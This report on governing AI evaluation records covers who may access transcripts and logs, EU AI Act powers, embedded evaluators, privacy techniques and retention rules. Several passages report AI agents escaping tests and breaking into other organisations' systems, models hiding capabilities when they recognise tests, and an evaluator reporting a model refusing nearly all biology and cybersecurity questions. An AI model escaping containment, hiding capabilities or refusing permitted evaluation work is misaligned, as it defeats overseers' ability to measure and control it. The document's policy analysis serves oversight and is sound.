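In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access earlier. As a result, some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them. OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

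Epoch AI then published an account of the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch AI was preparing a held-out set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI also promised to inform future contributors more clearly about funding and access from the start.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Withholding only the solutions to 50 problems doesn't fully prevent this, because a capable team can solve some of them. ARC Prize has a stronger rule, which gives sponsors no privileged access to its private or semi-private tasks. ARC Prize also discloses its donors, which include AI companies.

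### The EU code's rule on evaluators' runs

Providers that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025), promise not to store or analyse what an external evaluator sends to the model, or what the model returns, unless the evaluator expressly allows it. The promise doesn't mention training, but a provider can hardly train on test runs without storing or analysing them. It also forbids less visible uses, such as having staff read the questions to find out what the evaluator is looking for.

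The code is voluntary, and this chapter covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The rule appears in the part on independent evaluations of those risks, so it probably doesn't protect an organisation like ARC Prize when it tests a released model for its own leaderboard. The rule also doesn't explain how an evaluator could check that the provider has stored nothing. An evaluator who needs the provider's cooperation may also find it hard to refuse permission.

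The strongest argument against a complete ban on storage is security. If someone steals an evaluator's login for a model with few safeguards, the provider may need the logs to detect the theft. The evaluator could permit storage only for that purpose and for a fixed period, and name the people who may read the logs. The provider could still keep timings and token counts, although even these are arguably information about the test's outputs.

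### Double-blind testing

In ordinary testing through a provider's servers, the weights stay secret but the provider can see the questions. If the evaluator runs a copy of the model on its own machines, the questions stay secret but the provider has to hand over the weights. Double-blind testing hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the provider.

The usual method is to run the model and the test together in a trusted execution environment, as Schnabl and colleagues did in Attestable Audits. Their prototype showed that the method can run, but it used a model with published weights and public benchmarks, so neither side risked exposing a secret. A convincing pilot would need a provider willing to load a commercially valuable model and an evaluator willing to do the same with an unpublished test.

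The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a priority. It also calls for secure access for independent third parties when models may be able to recognise a test and hide what they can do.

Double-blind testing makes mistakes in the test harder to find. OpenAI was able to find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read them. An independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could check for such mistakes by reading the test and a sample of the transcripts. The parties should also limit how many scores the provider receives, because it could otherwise adjust its model after each one.

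### Test items with dangerous content

Some tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. Leaks from these tests can be harder to fix than leaks of ordinary questions, which the evaluator can replace, because nobody can withdraw dangerous instructions once they have spread. The model's successful answers may be more dangerous than the questions, so the transcripts need at least as much protection as the test material.

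Evaluators can reduce the danger before a run starts by choosing harmless tasks that require similar skills, or by setting up cyber tests on isolated networks with invented targets. They can encrypt the questions, answer keys and transcripts separately, so that people who need one don't automatically get the others. They can publish the type of task and the overall scores without examples. This gives readers less to check, so a few cleared experts should review the full material.

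A provider's safety systems complicate these tests. Anthropic automatically scans the data it retains for harmful content, and may keep prompts and replies past the normal deletion date if they are part of a safety investigation. Dangerous test questions are more likely than ordinary ones to be kept longer for this reason. The safety systems may also block the test altogether. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

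Before sending the first question, an evaluator should agree with the provider on which account it will use, which safeguards will be off, and what will happen to any prompts the safety systems flag. The EU code supports part of this by having signatories give evaluators, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards.

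## Who may see the records

An evaluator who encrypts a transcript still has to decide who gets the key. That decision depends on both the reader and the record, because disclosing a patient's questions to a chatbot can harm different people than disclosing the transcript of a hacking test. The holder can also choose whether to hand over the raw record, black out parts of it, release only aggregate figures, or let the reader see everything on the holder's own premises.

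The table shows who is usually allowed to see the records as of late 2026. An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a provider's offices. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents.

| Party | Conversations and operating logs | Test records and internal documents | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A copy of their own personal data | None | EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 |
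| Deployer | Its own logs, raw | What the provider publishes or agrees to share | Contract |
| Provider's staff | Raw, if their role requires it | Raw, if their role requires it | Company policy, within the limits of the GDPR |
| External evaluator | None from users | Raw records of its own runs, often with reasoning text | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) or contract |
| Embedded evaluator | Usually none from customers | Raw, on the provider's systems, with exceptions | Contract |
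| Academic researcher | Aggregate figures, in a few pilots | What the provider publishes | Contract |
| National authority | Raw logs of high-risk systems, if the provider controls them | Documentation and data sets; source code as a last resort | AI Act, Articles 21 and 74 |
| AI Office | What it needs to check compliance | The same, plus access to the model | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
| Party to a lawsuit | What the court orders, such as a de-identified sample | What the court orders | Court order |

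Users, authorities and litigants can rely on the law. Evaluators and researchers mostly depend on terms that the provider can refuse or change.

### Roles, purposes and a log of who looked

Role-based access attaches permissions to a job rather than to a person, so someone who changes jobs loses the permissions of the old one. At the clinic with the missing appointments, a support engineer might see only timings and error codes, while whoever investigates the loss could open the full transcripts from that night. An auditor checking whether anyone altered the log would need only the hashes.

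Purpose limits restrict what a permitted reader may do with a record. The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes, so the clinic could hardly reuse the transcripts to rate its receptionists. Software enforces these limits badly because it can require a case number before opening a file but can't detect what the reader does with the contents afterwards.

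The organisation should log who opens each record, when, under which case number, and whether they export a copy. The staff whose access is logged should not be able to edit the log, and someone outside their team has to read it. The log also needs protection because it names staff and reveals which users they were investigating.

AI systems now read some of the records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An agent that reads records for someone should have its own entry in the access log and no wider permissions than that person has.

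### What EU authorities can demand

Article 21 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give a national authority the documents that show compliance if the authority makes a reasoned request. The provider must also give the authority access to the automatic logs required by Article 12, to the extent that it controls them. If an employer keeps a ranking tool's logs on its own servers, the authority has to ask the employer for them, and the Act separately requires the employer to cooperate.

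Article 74 goes further, letting the authority get full access to the documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test the system, remotely where suitable. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient. Neither article will have much effect on high-risk systems until the duties for those systems start to apply in December 2027.

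The AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

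Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's servers or by other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they learn confidential.

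Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act don't mention transcripts or logs. A test transcript should count as further information if the Commission needs it to assess compliance, but a provider could dispute the need. The AI Office has wider powers when the same company provides both an AI system and the model it runs on, as with a provider's own chatbot. In those cases it can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

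The Commission sent its first requests for information under Article 91 in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), dates them to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. August 24 is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

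One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests and that several Chinese companies had received binding ones, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German-language news-agency report.

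The August requests were probably binding, although Mätzler notes that their title, "Simple request for information", makes this less obvious. For requests about AI systems, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company may leave unanswered, from formal decisions. For requests about models, Article 91 makes no such distinction and obliges the provider to supply the information. According to Mondaq, a provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

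*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, where these incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so it had apparently not yet tested a model under Article 92.

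A provider answers a request for information with its own account of events. An open letter summarised by Uuk urges EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such accounts, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The criticism is fair, because if a provider reports twelve escapes, the AI Office can't tell from the number whether the provider searched the right logs. The AI Office could at least demand the raw records of a few test runs that it chooses itself.

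### What the EU code gives outside evaluators

Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. Samwald and colleagues say the evaluators should get the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning text of both where it exists. The version with the fewest safeguards matters because refusals can hide what a model can do.

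The provider can give access through its servers, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It does not have to do any of this for a model that meets the code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

The code also bars signatories from retaliating legally or technically against evaluators who publish unfavorable findings, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the signatory's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings.

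The delay can be longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards could therefore have to wait much longer to publish, but the exception should not delay a finding that the provider scored a test wrongly. However, the provider will be the first to judge whether the exception applies.

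The provider may store and analyse the evaluators' results from these tests only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the runs without permission. The code is stricter about evaluations that feed into a provider's own risk assessment, and bans storing runs from them.

The AI Office receives some raw test records as well. A provider's report on a model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five is very few. If a scoring fault affects one transcript in ten, the chance that all five samples miss it is

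```
0.9^5 ≈ 0.59
```

The office would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, so it should use its right to ask for more.

Outside evaluators may see fewer records than the AI Office. The code gives them access to a model to test, and so to the records of their own test runs, but not to the provider's internal test records, monitoring data or incident logs.

### Embedded evaluators

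Embedded evaluators are supposed to see AI companies' internal material. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had moved into its offices. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that they have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without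 revealing what it covers.

These terms are unusually good, and most of Anthropic's other evaluators don't have them. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only the highest tier, which METR has, includes access like an employee's.

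OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes its promise of source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. The assessments themselves are narrow:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
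- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.
- Transluce spends six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire studies the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

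The rule about employees is harmful mainly because Apollo cannot follow every lead into the records. If an engineer mentions a monitoring failure in a system outside the agreed scope, Apollo might be unable to open the logs or publish what the engineer told it. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge, and the terms support his conclusion. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

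A reviewer with confidential access can still publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report, on October 20 and November 5. It lists them as external reviews, so the embedded team may not have written them.

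A company's right of approval makes a published review harder to interpret. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning text and a version without safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers can't know whether the approval changed anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on access to four companies, is easier to interpret because it opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had no other redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Any evaluator could add such a statement with almost no effort.

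Financial ties are another weak point. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

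All of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 29, 2026, in which major AI companies committed to external auditors. Illinois' Senate Bill 315 includes an audit requirement. A company can't end a legally required audit because the findings are awkward, whereas an embedded evaluator stays only as long as the contract lasts. But an audit requirement doesn't by itself give the auditor access to any particular record. An auditor who only compares a company's published safety plan with its paperwork would see far less than METR's six people do at Anthropic.

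### Studying conversations without reading them

Researchers who want to know how people use AI rarely need to know what a particular person wrote. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, presented a tool in which Anthropic's model, Claude, reads conversations and people see only summaries of large groups of them. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the current procedure:

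1. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?"
2. Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample.
3. The software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group, or cluster.
4. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
5. Anthropic's staff review the remaining descriptions before outsiders see them.

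In 2026, METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each used it to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They chose their own questions and never saw the conversations. Anthropic could review their work only to protect user privacy and its own confidential information, to catch information that would help people break its usage rules, and to check accuracy. It redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters in each study, mostly to hide how users had got around safeguards, and gave a reason each time.

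The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. This finding applies only to consumer accounts because the pilot excluded business customers.

The method's main weakness is that nobody can open a conversation to check Claude's answer. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic withheld the results of one of the Oxford group's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading clusters. The researchers could practise on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but Anthropic (2026) found that some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations, which are less casual. A cleared outsider could compare a few hundred raw conversations with Claude's answers and publish the error rate.

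Anthropic also tested the privacy of the summaries by giving a team at Imperial College London the clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated the software's own phrasing. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size in response. The result is encouraging, but it is one test by one team, and later attackers will have better AI models and more time.

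Exact figures can also reveal groups that a minimum group size was meant to hide. If Anthropic reports a cluster of 100 conversations as 70 per cent "low" frustration and 29 per cent "medium", readers can work out that the one remaining conversation was "high". Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set of possible results S,

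```
Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]
```

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including someone's records can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely as it would be without them.

Suppose a provider wants to publish how many users asked about bankruptcy last month, and the true number is 130. One person can change this count by at most 1. The provider therefore adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. It might publish 127. The noise is larger than 6 in either direction only about one time in twenty:

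```
P(|noise| > 6) = e^(-6/2) ≈ 0.05
```

Suppose a man thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his neighbour is one of these users. Seeing the published figure can raise that to at most 62 per cent (1.65 / 2.65), even if he already knows about everyone else in the data.

An error of 6 hardly matters for a count of 130, but it would make a count of 4 useless. Each new count also weakens the protection. If the provider publishes ten such counts, the total ε can reach 5, and e^5 is about 148. To keep the total at 0.5, the provider must give each count an ε of 0.05, which makes errors of up to 60 normal. Counting conversations instead of users also requires more noise. If one user can have 20 conversations about bankruptcy, hiding that user takes 20 times as much.

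The noise that differential privacy adds to numbers doesn't protect the text beside them. A cluster description that mentions a clinic's unusual booking software might identify the clinic even if the count next to it is noisy. Differential privacy also can't help someone who has to investigate a single event, because it is designed to hide any one person's contribution. Anthropic's minimum sizes and reviews are easier to apply to text, but they don't provide a comparable guarantee.

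Redacted transcripts carry the greatest remaining risk of re-identification. In 2006, the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chatbot conversations often contain more detail than searches. A transcript without names may still mention an employer, a rare illness and a court date, and someone who knows two of these can learn the third. A holder should treat a redacted transcript as personal data and share it only under conditions.

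### Two models for access by researchers

Statistical offices have long had to let researchers use sensitive data without exposing anyone. Many follow the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at the UK's Office for National Statistics. It consists of five questions to consider before a researcher gets access. Anthropic's pilot shows how these questions might apply to AI records.

| Test | Question | Anthropic's pilot | Difficulty with AI records |
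|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Anthropic reviewed each proposal | The company that decides may be the subject of the research |
| Safe people | Will the researchers handle the data properly? | It chose three groups it already knew | Nobody independent accredits researchers |
| Safe settings | Could anyone remove the data? | Raw conversations stayed on its servers | Researchers couldn't check Claude's answers |
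| Safe data | What could the data themselves reveal? | Researchers got only clusters above a minimum size | Removing names from free text is not enough |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Staff read every cluster description | A quotation is harder to clear than a table |

A provider or a trusted third party could run a secure room where accredited researchers read raw transcripts and take out only results that someone has checked. The researchers would probably want AI tools for the analysis, so the room would need its own models, with no connection to outside servers.

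The statistical office model fits AI providers worst when it comes to approving projects and people. A statistical office has no particular reason to fear a study of household incomes, but a provider has an obvious interest in who studies its safety failures, so someone other than the provider should approve the projects.

Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act already works this way for very large online platforms and search engines. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the application and then requires the platform to provide the data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The rules for access to non-public data took effect on October 29, 2025.

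A platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, and it can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides, so a company can't simply refuse access because the data is confidential.

The article leaves out many AI records because it applies only to services that the Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some AI tools fall under the wider Act because they run on a platform it covers. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Act over the chatbot Grok, as Help Net Security notes. But a company that only sells access to a model is not a platform, and the test records of an unreleased model don't come from a public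 service. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to minors. This requirement suits research on consumer chats much better than research on an agent escaping from a test.

In a workable scheme for chat records, a regulator would approve researchers and projects, as under Article 40, and the raw text would stay in a secure room, as under the Five Safes. Test records would need a separate legal basis.

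### The providers' objections

Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, the way a company rewards an agent during training may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the agent cheats on tests. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies.

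A company can reduce the risk to its trade secrets without hiding the material. METR's embedded staff read it on company hardware and can't share what they learn with colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share even the architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Trade secrecy is a good reason to stop readers from copying or publishing something, but a weaker reason to stop a vetted reader under contract from seeing it.

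The security objection to wider access is that every additional reader has an account someone could steal. This is a strong argument for keeping weights and dangerous transcripts on the provider's machines, but a much weaker one for keeping scores, test settings or the timeline of an incident there. A provider that cites security should therefore have to make the case for each record separately.

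Privacy is the best reason to keep outsiders from reading customers' conversations, since the customers never agreed to an inspection. It rarely applies to test records, which usually contain invented tasks. But if outsiders such as METR can't read any of Anthropic's customer conversations, they can't check directly how often the safety filters miss misuse. A small team could read a random sample on the company's premises and take away only the error rate.

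## How long records are kept and how they are deleted

An outsider's right to see a record is of little use once the holder has deleted it. Laws on AI mostly set minimum periods for keeping records, while data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A company therefore has to choose a period for each kind of record and be able to justify it to anyone who complains that it is too short or too long.

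### Minimum periods in AI law

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to produce automatic logs, and two other articles govern how long those logs are kept. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that the period runs separately for each entry, starting when the system writes it, so an employer with a ranking tool could delete January's entries in July.

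Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Under Annex IV of the Act, this documentation includes test logs and signed, dated test reports. A provider must therefore keep its test logs twenty times as long as the minimum for operating logs. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties and the other rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

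For general-purpose models, the voluntary EU code sets the retention periods. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the same period for the general documentation that the code's transparency chapter requires. Neither rule mentions transcripts, so a signatory could apparently keep its description of a hacking test for ten years but delete the transcripts a week after the test, and nobody could then check the description.

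The code's rule on serious incidents has a similar gap. Signatories must keep what they gather about an incident for at least five years, and their report should describe the inputs and outputs that led to it. A signatory would have to look for those inputs and outputs in its ordinary logs, but the code sets no minimum period for keeping those logs. According to the code's introduction, such information may be lost or overwritten before the signatory learns of the incident.

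The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the developers of the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact sensitive passages in the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same rule. None of the three laws requires developers to keep the records of their tests.

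New York nearly required developers to keep records of their AI tests. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required them to keep information on specific tests and their results for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The final version replaced that text before it took effect and dropped the requirement. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new state office can write rules under the act and consider further reporting requirements, but it is unclear whether it could restore the requirement to keep test records.

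Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The developer must also show the auditor any material the audit reasonably requires, but it may forbid the auditor to take notes or keep copies, and the act doesn't require the developer to keep that material. The report may therefore be the only record left if someone disputes the audit years later.

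| Record | Minimum period | What starts the clock | Legal source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system, held by the provider | Six months | Not stated; presumably the writing of each entry | AI Act, Article 19; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| The same logs, held by the deployer | Six months | The same | AI Act, Article 26(6); same dates |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system, including test logs | Ten years | The system goes on the market or into service | AI Act, Article 18; same dates |
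| Description of a general-purpose model's evaluations and safeguards | Ten years | The model goes on the market | EU code, safety chapter; voluntary, July 2025 |
| General model documentation | Ten years | The model's release | EU code, transparency chapter; voluntary, July 2025 |
| Serious-incident documentation | Five years | The incident or the writing of the document, whichever is later | EU code, safety chapter; voluntary, July 2025 |
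| Passages blacked out of published safety documents | Five years | Not stated; presumably publication | California, in force since January 2026; New York, from January 2027; Illinois, signed July 2026 |
| Unredacted audit report | Time in deployment plus five years | The end of deployment, for the last five years | Illinois; audits begin in 2028 |
| Test records of the most capable models | None | – | California, New York and Illinois |

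### How the GDPR limits these periods

The storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, has to choose one, tell people how long it is or how it was chosen, and be able to justify it to a regulator.

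A retention period is justified by the purpose of the records and when that purpose ends. Suppose a German employer wants to keep the ranking tool's logs in case a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. German law generally gives the applicant two months after the rejection to make a written claim, and another three months after that to go to court. Those five months, plus some time for a lawsuit to reach the employer, justify keeping the logs for about six months, but not for three years. If the employer also wants to know whether the tool's scores drift over several years, it can keep monthly averages for each group of applicants, because measuring drift doesn't require names.

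A legal minimum makes it easier to justify keeping logs. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen notes that "necessity" is often hard to quantify, and that companies can cite the AI Act's six-month minimum. A company that keeps its logs for two years still needs a separate reason for the other eighteen months.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the data are no longer needed for their original purpose or when people withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. The controller normally has one month to respond. It can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, if it needs them for legal claims, or if erasure would seriously impair certain kinds of research.

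The two laws defer to each other. Article 19 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law, while Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception to the right to erasure where the law requires data to be kept. A rejected applicant who asks for erasure in month two could cite Article 19, and the employer could cite Article 17. The employer probably has the better case as long as the log contains no more than its purpose requires. The six-month rule is a weak justification for keeping the applicant's whole CV in the log when a reference number and a score would do.

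### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

The table gives the main terms the three companies had published by late 2025. The companies change these terms fairly often, so a customer should check the current version before relying on any figure. An API is the interface through which other companies build a model into their own software.

| Company | Consumer chats | Business use | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
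|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, 30 days | API: up to 30 days by default; ChatGPT Enterprise: the customer decides | No fixed limit if OpenAI needs them for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data if the user allows training | API: up to 30 days by default | Text up to two years; safety scores up to seven years |
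| Google | Gemini app: 18 months by default, adjustable by the user; 72 hours with activity saving off | Paid Gemini API: 55 days, to detect abuse | Chats read by human reviewers: up to three years |

For Google, the last column covers chats that its reviewers read to improve the service as well as to catch misuse. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, but deleting the account's history doesn't delete them. Anthropic's 30-day retention period has since become a minimum for its most capable models.

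Business customers usually have to apply for zero data retention, the policy that ARC Prize requires for its tests, and it has exceptions:

- Features that work by storing data, such as uploaded files, saved conversations and jobs that run overnight, generally fall outside it.
- OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for human review.
- Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, though not the text they classified.
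- Google stores prompts and replies for 30 days if the customer lets the model consult Google Search.
- Billing data, such as the number of tokens in each request, remain.

Zero data retention also shifts record-keeping to the deployer. A deployer of a high-risk system can't ask the provider for last month's text, so it has to store whatever it needs for its own purposes and for an investigation.

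### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can override all of these terms. The New York Times and other publishers claim in a copyright suit that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT can reproduce parts of them. ChatGPT's logs are evidence of how often that happens. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs, even if a user had requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

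The publishers argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence every day, and that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI replied that this was speculation, and that the order broke its promises to users, conflicted with privacy laws and would take a great deal of engineering work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

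OpenAI was right that nobody had shown that deleted chats differed from retained ones, but this was impossible to check while OpenAI was deleting them. Keeping a random sample of deleted chats for a few weeks could have settled the question while exposing far fewer people than an order covering hundreds of millions of users.

The order also created a problem under EU law. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state, so it does not cover an American court order. OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims, and it is doubtful whether that exception covers the deleted chats of every European user.

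On October 9, 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

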